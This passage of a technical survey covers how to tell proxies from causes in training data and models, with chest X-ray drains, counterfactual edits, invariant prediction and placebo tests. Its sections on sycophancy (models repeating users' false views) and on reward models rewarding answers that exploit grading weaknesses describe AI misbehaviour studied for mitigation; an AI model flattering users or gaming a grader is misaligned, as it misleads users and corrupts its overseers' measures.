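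For numerical data, the most common test uses the partial correlation between C and Y given S. When S is an exact copy of C, the formula for this correlation becomes zero divided by zero. Depending on the software, the developer may get an error message or a number produced by rounding.

The algorithm breaks down only when the proxy is an exact or nearly exact copy of the cause. Suppose the drain and the lung disagree in 1 per cent of images, equally often in either direction, and 10 per cent of the labels are again wrong. In 1,000 images, the ten or so disagreements would raise the average G² for the lung, given the drain, to about 35, far above the cutoff of 5.99. The algorithm would usually be right to keep the edge between lung and label and remove the one between drain and label. With 100 images and perhaps one disagreement, it would often fail.

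### Faithfulness

Faithfulness means the data contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. It holds for the rated answers but fails in the two cases with exact copies.

Textbook violations of faithfulness usually involve a coincidence, such as one variable affecting another along two paths whose effects cancel exactly. Chance can also hide a real dependence in a small sample, and *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) notes that such apparent violations can be quite common. By contrast, a stable policy, such as draining every collapsed lung, can keep producing an exact copy.

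Developers cannot confirm faithfulness from correlations. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) gives a three-variable example in which faithfulness fails even though every correlation and partial correlation is nonzero. One variable acts on another only by reversing the sign of a random quantity that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The reversal leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no test of conditional independence can detect this causal link.

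Recent work recognises the problem of exact and nearly exact copies. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) describes them as likely wherever measurements are almost indistinguishable, such as readings from neighbouring points on a climate grid. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) addresses a problem similar to that of merged X-ray collections. It adds a variable that records which dataset each observation came from, and this variable determines every property that is constant within a dataset. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for how well time-series discovery methods withstand violated assumptions, tests faithfulness with cancelling paths but leaves deterministic relations for future work, so good results on it would provide little evidence about how a method handles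 exact copies.

*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes several older methods that adapt causal discovery to such data. Some remove any variable that others determine, while others add tests to detect the copying. These methods still recover the graph only up to a class of equivalent graphs. In the X-ray example, the lung and the drain determine each other, so a rule that removes determined variables could discard either one.

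### Several Markov boundaries

A more accurate output would list both explanations. A Markov boundary of the label is a minimal set of variables that, once known, leaves the other variables with no further information about the label. Under faithfulness, the label has only one Markov boundary. When the drain copies the lung, the label has two, the lung alone and the drain alone.

This situation is called equivalent information. *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020) gives the conditions for it. Applied to C and S, they require that each predicts the label and that neither adds information once the other is known. The rated answers fail the second condition because agreement still adds information once correctness is known, so agreement is their only Markov boundary. Counting Markov boundaries therefore distinguishes the two kinds of screening, while testing whether I(Y;C|S) = 0 does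 not, because it holds in both.

*On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects* (Wang and Wang, 2017) proves that no measure of causal strength can meet its criteria for a reasonable measure when a variable belongs to some but not all of the label's boundaries. The measure must depend only on the joint distribution of the variables and change continuously with it. When the label has a single boundary, the measure must be zero for variables outside it and at least some positive amount for those inside.

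The proof adds a little noise to the case where the drain copies the lung. If we randomly change the recorded drain in a tiny share of images, the lung becomes the only boundary, so its strength must be at least about 0.53 bits. If we instead add the same amount of noise to the recorded lung, the drain becomes the only boundary, so the lung's strength must be zero. Both changes can be as small as we like, so no continuous measure can satisfy both requirements.

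They also give a test for whether the boundary is unique. The test finds one boundary, then drops each of its members in turn and searches for a new boundary among the remaining variables. If the original boundary adds no information about the label once a new one is known, the label has more than one boundary. For the X-rays, the first search might return the lung. With the lung dropped, the next search returns the drain. The lung adds nothing once the drain is known, so the boundary is not unique. The method worked well in simulations with ten possible causes, including one simulation in which a cause had an exact copy.

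Other methods list every boundary. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* introduces TIE*, which addresses a common problem in genetics, that many different sets of genes predict the same outcome equally well. As *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* explains, TIE* finds one boundary, removes some of its variables from the data, searches again, and keeps any new set that predicts as well as the first. It repeats this for each new set until it finds no more.

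*Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults* extracts all the boundaries for survival, treats each as a candidate set of direct causes, and reports a range of estimated effects. A developer could similarly treat the list of boundaries as a set of rival explanations that the training data cannot separate. The list can be long because alternatives multiply. Ten variables with one exact copy each give 1,024 boundaries.

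### Limits of independence tests

All of these methods rely on tests of conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove a limit on such tests for continuous conditioning variables, such as a sharpness score. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5 per cent of the time for every distribution in which conditional independence holds, it also detects real dependence at most 5 per cent of the time.

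A continuous variable can encode information in its later decimal places. For example, the eighth decimal of an image's sharpness score could be even whenever the lung is collapsed and odd otherwise. The exact score would then determine the state of the lung, so knowing the lung's state would add no information. A test that compares images with similar scores would miss the eighth decimal and wrongly indicate that it does. No test can rule out every such arrangement from a finite sample.

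Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, considers a weaker guarantee, under which the error rate must eventually settle at 5 per cent for each distribution, but no single sample size has to be enough for all of them. This helps somewhat. Some tests eventually detect every real dependence more often than they raise false alarms, but no test has a chance of detection that approaches certainty for every dependence.

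Neither result applies to a yes-or-no proxy such as the drain, because the developer can split the data into images with and without a drain and run an ordinary independence test in each group. Splitting a continuous proxy into two groups does not solve the problem. If a developer divides images into "sharp" and "blurred", sharpness still varies within each group, and the lung may seem to add information only because it correlates with the remaining differences in sharpness.

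In practice, tests fail mainly for reasons other than hidden decimals. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) studied a widely used test that first estimates how the other variables depend on the conditioning variable. Errors in that estimate were a key cause of false alarms. A setting that controls how the test compares values of the conditioning variable was necessary for detecting real dependence, but it also tended to increase false alarms. Developers should therefore try such a test on simulated data that resemble their own before relying on it.

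### Invariant causal prediction

A different approach uses data from several hospitals and does not assume faithfulness. If a set of variables contains all the direct causes of the label, the relation between that set and the label should be the same at every hospital, as long as the hospitals assign labels in the same way. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) tests every set of candidate variables for this property and keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

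Suppose half the X-rays at hospital A and a fifth of those at hospital B show a collapsed lung. Hospital A drains 80 per cent of collapsed lungs before the X-ray, and hospital B drains 40 per cent. At both hospitals, 2 per cent of lungs that have not collapsed have a drain, and 10 per cent of labels are wrong.

| Set of variables | What the test compares | Hospital A | Hospital B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
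| None | Share of positive labels | 0.50 | 0.26 | No |
| Drain | Share of positive labels among images with a drain | 0.88 | 0.77 | No |
| Lung | Share of positive labels among collapsed lungs | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Lung and drain | Share of positive labels among collapsed lungs with a drain | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |

The lung is the only variable in both of the sets that pass, so the method correctly returns the lung. (The test also compares the other groups, such as images without a drain, but these do not change the outcome.)

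If both hospitals drained every collapsed lung and no others, the drain alone would pass as well. No variable would then belong to every passing set, and the method would return nothing. That is better than the PC algorithm's result, because the developer learns that the data are not enough to identify the cause. The method also returns nothing if the hospitals are identical, because every set then passes, including the empty one.

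The environments therefore have to differ in the coupling between proxy and cause, and also in how common the label is. If half the X-rays at each hospital showed a collapsed lung, the empty set would pass and the method would return nothing, even if the hospitals drained different shares of their patients.

The method can also reveal that a rater rewards agreement rather than correctness. Suppose a second group of users is right no more often than chance, so that half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones agree with them. The approval rate for correct answers falls from 0.76 in the first group to 0.55 in the second, while the rate for answers that agree with the user stays at 0.9. The method therefore correctly identifies agreement as the cause of approval.

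### Choosing between models that fit equally well

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on the error of any observational method when the data contain no separating cases. Suppose two rules fit every observation but disagree on a share d of possible edits to the examples. On each edit where they disagree, whatever rule a learner chooses must disagree with at least one of them. If the rule it disagrees with more is the true one, the learner is therefore wrong on at least d/2 of all possible edits. More data of the same kind does not lower this limit. For edits that add or remove the drain, the lung rule and the drain rule always disagree, so d = 1 and the limit is one half.

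The researchers illustrate the problem with images of three handwritten digits. The first digit indicates which of the other two matters, and the label is 1 if the indicated digit is at least five. In training, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. When they edited one digit, the networks gave the wrong label in 26 per cent of cases, exactly as often as a rule based on colour would. Giving one digit in ten a random colour in training reduced this error rate to 3 per cent.

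Their own method keeps a list of candidate explanations and looks for an edit for which the candidates predict different results. It makes the edit, observes the result and discards the candidates that predicted something else. It stops when the remaining candidates predict the same result for every permitted edit. If the true explanation was on the original list, those predictions are correct.

That condition is easy to violate without noticing. The researchers built some networks that bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. All the candidates agreed about that unit, so the method had no basis for testing it, and in one setting 97 per cent of the resulting guarantees were void. Twenty additional random edits exposed 69 per cent of these. Developers should therefore reserve part of their testing budget for tests that the current hypotheses give no reason to run.

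### What someone has to measure first

Every method in this section needs variables that someone has already measured or knows how to vary. The PC algorithm cannot discover a drain from pixels alone, because it needs one column of data for the drain and another for the lung. The sharpness detectors don't need such a column, but only because Zhang and colleagues named the property and could alter it in software.

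Existing records may not include the properties that a dataset check needs. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, built using images from 39 centres in seven countries, that checks X-ray collections for known proxies before training. The header field describing the image gave the X-ray beam's direction in only 56.5 per cent of files. Where it did, relying on it would have mislabelled a side view as a frontal one in 2.9 per cent of cases. The tool therefore detects such properties from the images.

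It can also erase text and markers. It removed them completely from 88.5 per cent of test images, and another 8.9 per cent had none. In a follow-up test, a network trained on the original images to identify the type of frontal view became less accurate when the text was removed, which suggests it had relied on the text. Networks trained without the text did not have this problem.

Errors in a column can do more harm than leaving the column out, because they can reverse the conclusion. Suppose every collapsed lung has a drain, no sound lung does, and the labels are accurate. Annotators record C (the lung) and S (the drain) for 1,000 images, never missing a drain but misreading the lung in 20. The table then appears to contain 20 separating cases, and the label matches the drain in all of them. The PC algorithm would connect the drain to the label and leave the lung unconnected, and the developer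 might conclude that the labeller had looked only at drains. A second reading of those 20 images would correct the mistake.

Selby and colleagues took their list of suspected proxies from published cases and from a team of radiologists and data scientists. A proxy missing from both sources would have no column in the data, so none of these methods would test for it.

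## How do counterfactual examples separate proxy from cause?

If a collection contains no X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain, a developer can try to make some. A counterfactual example is a copy of an existing example with only one feature changed. Editing the drain out of an X-ray of a collapsed lung, or painting one into an X-ray of a sound lung, produces a combination that the collection lacks. The new information comes from whoever decides what to change and how to label the result.

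### Proxy edits and cause edits

A proxy edit changes the proxy S but keeps the cause C and the label the same, while a cause edit changes C and the label but keeps S the same. In the collection where the drain is always present, both kinds of edit fill the same two rows.

| Original image | Edit | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, drain | Remove the drain | Collapsed, no drain | 1 |
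| Sound, no drain | Add a drain | Sound, drain | 0 |
| Collapsed, drain | Re-expand the lung | Sound, drain | 0 |
| Sound, no drain | Collapse the lung | Collapsed, no drain | 1 |

A proxy edit trains the model to ignore the drain, but a model that gave every image the same output would also ignore it. The model has to learn to use the lung from the original labels.

A cause edit teaches the model that the lung matters, and nobody needs to identify the proxy first. Every feature the edit leaves unchanged, including a corner mark that no one has noticed, now appears with the opposite label. But any feature that changes along with the lung could still serve as a proxy. If the editing software always brightens the image when it re-expands a lung, brightness becomes a new proxy.

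Editing in only one direction also fails to rule out the drain as a proxy. Suppose the developer removes drains from images of collapsed lungs but never adds them to images of lungs that aren't collapsed. The rule "report a collapse if the lung is collapsed or a drain is visible" then fits every image, but it would raise a false alarm for every recovered patient whose drain is still in. All the edited images would also be labeled "collapsed", so traces of the editing software could become a proxy, as contrast could with the generated X-rays.

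### What Theorem 1 guarantees

To block the proxy in their study of sounds and videos, Xu and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for any change in the output when an edit changes the proxy. Leaving out the scene, the loss is

E[(f(C,S) − Y)²] + λ E[(f(C,S) − f(C,S′))²],

where S′ is a randomly chosen value of the proxy and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the label depends on the cause C and not on the proxy S, that both can be determined from the input, and that the edit changes only S. Under these assumptions, μ(C), the average label given C, has the lowest training error of any model whose output does not change with S. No model predicts better than μ(C) once S and C vary independently.

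As before, the proof splits the error into a reducible part and label noise. For a model h(C) that ignores S, the reducible part is lowest when h = μ. Neither part involves S, so the error stays the same when the coupling breaks.

In the linear model of the X-rays, the output is pS + qC, where S is the drain, C is the lung, and S, C and the label each equal +1 or −1. When the drain and the lung both always match the label, any p and q that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and gradient descent reached p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. The penalty is the average squared change in the output when the drain is set at random. Half the time the drain changes and the output moves by 2p, so the penalty is ½ × (2p)² = 2p². This is 1.62 for the model that gradient descent reached and zero for one that relies only on the lung. With the penalty weighted by λ, the total loss is (p + q − 1)² + 2λp², which for any positive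 λ reaches zero only at p = 0 and q = 1.

In the simulation with exact coupling, the penalty reduced the decoupled error from 0.18 to 0.002. Any λ between 0.1 and 10 worked. The penalty also helped when a pretrained image network had to match coloured digits to musical tones. With the colours shuffled, the network produced the right tone 16 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 93 per cent of the time after training with the penalty.

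The edited examples matter more than the penalty. Adding them to the training set with their labels gave an error of 0.0012, about the same as the penalty's 0.0011. The penalty did better when labels were scarce, because it compares two outputs and needs no label. With 2 per cent of examples labelled, its error was 0.0036, against 0.0055 for labelled edits. The penalty has to be applied at or near the output. When Xu and colleagues applied it to the first layer, the error was still 0.083.

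### When the assumptions fail

Xu and colleagues concede that the theorem is close to a definition, since a model that is not allowed to use S can only use C. The theorem is useful in practice for its list of conditions.

Counterfactual examples can teach a model to use the intended cause only if the input reveals it. A network trained to predict beer drinking from knee X-rays, and made to ignore sex, clinic and scanner, would probably have nothing left to use. If an image shows the lung only faintly, ignoring the chest drain makes the model less accurate. The theorem's guarantee that invariance loses no accuracy applies only when the intended cause, C, can be read fully from the input.

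The edit must not change the cause. Suppose the software turns a collapsed lung into a healthy one whenever it removes a drain, and a healthy lung into a collapsed one whenever it adds a drain. In the linear model, the penalty becomes 2(p + q)². With λ = 1, the best value of p + q falls from 1 to 1/3, and nothing in the loss determines how to divide it between the drain and the lung. The model becomes less confident but relies on the drain as much as before.

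The theorem also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Xu and colleagues used recoloured copies of real videos to try the penalty on MMAudio, a pretrained model that generates sound for video. Turning a video grey changed the type of sound 70.8 per cent of the time before this training and 54.2 per cent afterwards. But the effect of playing the video backwards, which can change what should be heard, fell by about as much (from 58.3 to 43.1 per cent), and the effect of rotating the colours hardly changed. The training seems to have made the model generally less sensitive to its input.

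Finally, the edits have to cover every proxy. Proposition 3 considers several proxies, S₁ to S_L, each an exact copy of C. If training enforces invariance to all but one, a model can infer C from the remaining one. Such a model satisfies the penalty and fits the training data perfectly, but fails as badly as before when that proxy no longer matches the cause. For example, removing every drain doesn't help if a corner mark also appears on exactly the images that show a collapsed lung.

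A simulation with three proxies shows how much this depends on exact copying. The entries are errors after decoupling.

| How often each proxy matches the cause | No proxies edited | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1597 | 0.1710 | 0.2005 | 0.0001 |
| 80% | 0.0040 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 60% | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

When the three proxies were exact copies, editing two of them increased the error, apparently because the model relied more heavily on the third, but when the proxies were imperfect, editing each one reduced the error.

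### Training on edited chest X-rays

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) edited the proxy in real X-rays. The diagnosis was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the proxy was the camera view. In a PA view, the beam enters through the patient's back, usually with the patient standing. An AP view, in which the beam enters through the chest, is often used because the patient is too ill to stand.

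The generator RadCF edits an X-ray in three steps. First, it compresses the image and gradually converts it into a noise-like code, using the recorded view, sex, age and effusion status. This code is meant to hold what is particular to that patient. Second, it changes the recorded view. Third, it reverses the conversion using the updated record, which should produce an X-ray of the same patient seen from the other side.

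The researchers selected images from ChestX-ray14 so that view predicted effusion to varying degrees. The most biased set had 5,053 AP images without effusion and 31 with it, and 156 PA images without effusion and 664 with it. Guessing effusion from the view alone would be right for 96.8 per cent of these images. The screening is still incomplete, since the other 187 of the 5,904 images are separating cases.

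Editing the view showed that the model relied on it. As the bias rose over ten levels, the share of diagnoses that changed with the view rose from 11 to 47 per cent, while the effect of flips and small colour changes stayed steady. In a separate experiment, the researchers added view-edited copies to the training data and compared this with two standard remedies. The results below are for the strongest bias.

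| Training data | Diagnoses changed by a view edit | AUC, real images | AUC, view-edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased set | 0.593 | 0.703 | 0.531 |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 0.468 | 0.734 | 0.581 |
| Crops, rotations and colour changes | 0.655 | 0.714 | 0.528 |
| View-edited copies added | 0.115 | 0.712 | 0.683 |

The fall from 0.593 to 0.115 is large, even given how much the untreated rate varied between the five training runs (standard deviation 0.197). The untreated rate was 0.070 when view and effusion were only weakly related, so the edits removed most of the added reliance. Random crops and colour changes did not help, which is unsurprising because they do not change the view.

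On real images, however, the four networks differed little, and duplicating the rare combinations gave the highest AUC. The evidence that edited copies helped comes almost entirely from other edited images, so its reliability is limited by the quality of the editing.

### Can the editor be trusted?

An image generator can learn the same coupling from its training data. Suppose a developer trains one only on the collection where every collapsed lung appears with a drain, then uses it to remove the drain from an image of a collapsed lung. Every image without a drain that it has seen shows a sound lung, so it may well re-expand the lung too, and its training loss does not discourage this. Labelling the result "collapsed" would teach the diagnostic model that some sound lungs are collapsed.

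Xing and colleagues were in a better position because their generators were apparently trained on ChestX-ray14 as a whole, which included many separating cases missing from the biased selections used to train the diagnostic networks. A hospital whose sources all link drain and collapse would first need images from elsewhere. The researchers also used one generator to make training images and another to test the result, since a network could otherwise appear robust by learning patterns peculiar to a single generator.

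They checked whether an edit that changes nothing returned the original image, and whether an edit followed by its reverse did too. They then used separate classifiers to test whether only the intended attribute had changed. After a view edit, the classifiers' output matched the new view in 99.6 per cent of images and the original sex in 94.8 per cent. It matched the original effusion status in only 72.6 per cent, compared with 81 to 83 per cent after edits to sex or age. View edits may therefore alter the fluid shown in some images, although part of the gap may be due to the use of different classifiers for the two views.

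The patient code should contain no information about the view, but a simple classifier could recover the view from it with an AUC of 0.97. The edit closest to removing a drain was removing support devices from X-rays in a Brazilian collection, which succeeded in only about 73 per cent of cases according to the device classifier.

A classifier's output can itself become a proxy for the quality of an edit. One rival to RadCF, tuned against classifiers, changed the effusion reading in 99.1 per cent of cases, but its images were by far the least realistic. The measured success rate for the same RadCF effusion edits ranged from 32 to 47 per cent across six independent classifiers, although the classifiers agreed on the ranking of the competing generators. To check the edits without relying on another network, a radiologist could read a random sample of the edited images without being told the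 intended change.

In *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) edit the cause, the bird, rather than the proxy, the background. In photographs where land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water, their software outlines the bird and paints the other kind in its place. This leaves the background unchanged, which limits how much of the image the generator can damage. The method works less well when the proxy is the view used for an X-ray, because the view affects the whole image.

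The method uses the original, biased classifier to discard failed edits. It keeps an edited image only if the classifier's confidence in the old class drops and the repainted region contributes enough to the new class. This assumes that the classifier relies at least partly on the bird. If it used only the background, even a perfect edit of the bird would not change its output, and the filter would discard good images. The method is therefore better suited to classifiers that rely partly on a proxy than to those that rely on it entirely.

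### Which label should an edited example get?

Editing the drain out of an image doesn't change whether the lung is collapsed, so an accurate label can stay. Labels from the rater who rewards agreement may be wrong even before any editing. Suppose a developer adds a copy of each of the 1,000 rated answers, with its agreement reversed and its correctness unchanged. The table gives the approval rate in the combined data under four ways of labelling.

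| Source of labels | Correct, agrees | Correct, disagrees | Wrong, agrees | Wrong, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater judges the copies | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Copies keep the original labels | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Fact-checker judges the copies only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Fact-checker judges everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sending the copies back to the same rater changes nothing. If the copies keep the old labels, agreement no longer affects approval. Correct answers still do better than wrong ones, at 0.76 against 0.48, but only because they agreed with users more often to begin with. (The penalty of Xu and colleagues would lead to the same figures.) On a subject full of popular misconceptions, correct answers might agree 40 per cent of the time and wrong ones 80 per cent. Correct answers would then get 0.48 and wrong ones 0.76, and the model would learn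 to prefer wrong answers even though it ignored agreement.

Cause edits have a similar problem, because the usual rule is to reverse the label when C changes. The rater approved 180 of the 200 wrong answers that agreed with the user, so correcting one of these and reversing its label would usually mark the corrected answer as bad. In both cases, the edited example needs a new label from someone who can check correctness, and ideally the original does too.

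### Edited and synthetic text

People can edit the cause in a text directly. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A worker might change "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2 per cent.

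The results for a small recurrent network show why the originals and the revisions have to be used together.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both, 3,400 in all | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% |

In the original reviews, words such as "horror" were associated with negative verdicts and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers had no reason to change the genre, so in the revised reviews the same words were associated with the opposite verdict. Training only on the revised reviews replaces one misleading association with its reverse, but in the combined set the two cancel. The last row shows that the gain did not come from having more text.

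BERT, a pretrained language model, had less room to improve. It scored 82.2 per cent on revised reviews after training on 1,700 originals, and 95.1 per cent after training on both sets. Training on the combined data usually improved scores on other kinds of text too. On Amazon product reviews, BERT scored 85.1 per cent after training on the combined data, compared with 80.0 per cent after training on the same number of original reviews.

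The edits left traces that let BERT distinguish revised reviews from originals 77.3 per cent of the time. Because the workers revised equal numbers in each direction, those traces did not predict whether a review was positive or negative. The work is slow, at about five minutes per review, and the whole study, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

A program can more easily generate cases that separate proxy from cause when the proxy is a separate part of the prompt, such as a user's stated opinion. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned examples from 17 public language datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then added a user who agreed or disagreed with each claim regardless of whether it was true. The correct answers came from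 the datasets' labels, so no rater could reward agreement.

After a short round of training on these prompts, Google's Flan-PaLM models repeated users' views 4.7 to 10.0 per cent less often on questions with no correct answer. Before this training, the models mostly rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when asked directly, but endorsed them when the user did. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected them almost every time.

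The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead began to agree with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it could not distinguish true training claims from false ones. A separating case helps only if the model can detect the intended cause in it. Otherwise, the user's opinion appears to be right at random, and the model may learn to guess. The researchers had therefore removed the claims that each model got wrong when no user's opinion was given, and a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically when they skipped this step.

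This success on arithmetic may not conflict with Azarbal and colleagues' finding that corrections about capital cities did not protect a model on GCD problems, because the false sums were an easier test of generalisation. Their prompts had almost the same format as the training claims and asked only for "agree" or "disagree". Every sum was also false, so a model that always disagreed would have scored perfectly.

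### Counterfactual pairs for reward models

A reward model learns from pairs of answers, so developers can add pairs that separate quality from style. *RRM* (2024) tries to stop reward models from rewarding features unrelated to the prompt by comparing answers to a prompt with random answers to other prompts. A random answer can be long and well formatted but fail to address the prompt. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found this approach effective.

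Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine edits to the intended cause with pairs of answers that should tie. In their method, Crome, a language model lists what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of those respects. The reward model learns to prefer the better version, and nobody has to list the proxies.

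Rewriting an answer to make it clearer may also make it longer, so training on these pairs alone could make the model favor longer answers. Crome therefore also pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question, which neither answers, and labels them a tie. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores, the model's probability of preferring the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), and training pushes this towards one half, where the scores are equal. This helps only if what the model learns from irrelevant answers carries over to relevant ones, which the tie labels don't guarantee.

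Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4 per cent, with larger gains on safety (13.2) and reasoning (7.2). These gains depend on the language model that writes the pairs. If it treats a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, its rewrites will train the reward model to do the same.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem remains. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 matched pairs, each with a good answer and one that exploits a weakness in grading, and found that the models failed severely on particular types of exploit. It then used a small set of such pairs to find the internal directions associated with the exploits, and removed those directions from the part of the model that computes the score. This worked better than fine-tuning and preserved the models' general ability, but it still requires examples of each kind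 of exploit.

### Why balancing cannot remove every proxy

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that a developer who balances a dataset until no simple feature predicts the label, hoping to avoid choosing proxies, will remove either too little or too much. Their first example has four training texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it would then misread "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

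Balancing pairs of words as well would require adding "very good" with a negative label, and the other three texts with their labels reversed. The data would then contain no information about sentiment. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn, while stopping earlier leaves some combinations that a capable model can exploit. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing often helps, but they leave open whether any intermediate amount removes all the misleading correlations and keeps enough of the useful ones.

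Counterfactual editing avoids the second problem because someone decides which feature should determine the label, and the edits preserve that relationship. A reviewer who rewrites "very good" as "not good" also changes the label, so the meaning of the text still predicts it. Proxy edits do not avoid the first problem, because one unedited exact copy is enough to cause it (Proposition 3). Cause edits can avoid it, but only if they change only the cause.

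Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether every such correlation should be removed. Someone who asks who the president is, without giving a year, usually wants the current one, although that answer would be wrong in another context. Similarly, a hospital may want its system to use a visible drain as evidence when the lung is hard to see. Training the system to ignore drains would make it safer for untreated patients and somewhat less accurate for treated ones, and the hospital cannot tell from the data which it should prefer.

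## What do interventions on the trained model show?

Developers can also test a finished model by editing the proxy in an example and checking whether the output changes. This test measures which features the model uses, while dataset checks can only show which features are available to it.

### The proxy's effect and the cause's effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a yes-or-no feature on a model f as the difference between its average output when someone sets the feature to 1 and when someone sets it to 0. For the proxy this is

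E[f | do(S=1)] − E[f | do(S=0)],

with C kept as it is in every example. The effect of the cause is the same difference for C, with S kept as it is.

Suppose a network has learned from the X-ray collection where the drain is always present. A developer edits test images so that all four combinations of drain and collapsed lung, each present or absent, are equally common, and the network reports a collapsed lung at these invented rates.

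| | Drain | No drain | Effect of the drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Sound lung | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Effect of the collapse | 0.08 | 0.16 | |

On average, the presence of a drain raises the rate at which the network reports a collapsed lung by 0.79, and the presence of a collapse raises it by 0.12. A held-out test contains only collapsed lungs with drains and sound lungs without them. The network is right on 95.5 per cent of these images, but on only 16.5 per cent of images with the other two combinations. In the held-out test, it reports a collapse at a rate of 0.96 when both features are present and 0.05 when neither is. The difference of 0.91 is the sum of the two effects, which the test cannot separate because it never includes one feature without the other.

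The average effect depends on the mix of patients. If only one lung in ten had collapsed, the drain's average effect would be 0.82. Effects can also cancel out in the average, for example if a drain raised the score for some patients and lowered it for others. *CEBaB* (2022), which studies how concepts affect language models, therefore also defines the effect for a single example.

### Why a test needs placebo edits

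A model's output may change because the model reacts to almost any disturbance. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with MMAudio, the video-to-sound generator. They generated sound for 24 real videos and edited versions of them, using three random seeds and keeping the seed the same within each comparison. They counted how often an edit changed the type of sound.

| Edit | Type of sound changed |
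|---|---|
| Brightness raised by 2 per cent | 22% |
| Video played backwards | 44% |
| Video turned grey | 62% |
| Random noise, same size as turning grey | 60% |
| Colours rotated | 54% |
| Random noise, same size as rotating colours | 65% |

Random noise disturbed MMAudio's output about as much as altering the colours did, so the researchers concluded that the generator is fragile in general and did not attribute the effect to colour. Without the two noise rows, these results would look like good evidence that MMAudio infers sounds from colours.

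The test doesn't rule out reliance on colour either. It matched the edits by their pixel-level error, but noise may be more unfamiliar to a network than a recoloured video with the same error. Testing the direction in which the sound changes would be more informative. If the model relied on colour, recolouring a video should shift the sound towards whatever usually accompanies the new colour, while noise should not consistently shift it that way.

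Tests of language models have the same problem. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence as a placebo, it changed its answer 14.1 per cent of the time. The amount of text the placebo alters also matters. On one question about patient care, a smaller model changed its answer 6 per cent of the time when a paraphrase altered 5 per cent of the text, and 14 per cent of the time when it altered 60 per cent.

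Yang and colleagues therefore matched each paraphrase to the real edit by the amount of text changed. With this control, they repeated an earlier study that had found that gender and writing style influenced medical advice. Only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant, all in tests of exaggerated, "colourful" language on the smaller of two models.

A strict control could also hide real effects, so the researchers checked that the method could detect one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male. Its answer changed 87 per cent of the time, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. Adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answer.

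Counting changed answers can miss small effects. Swapping the gender in short biographies of professors and nurses changed Qwen3-32B's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing the gender to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The model was usually too confident for a shift of this size to change its answer.

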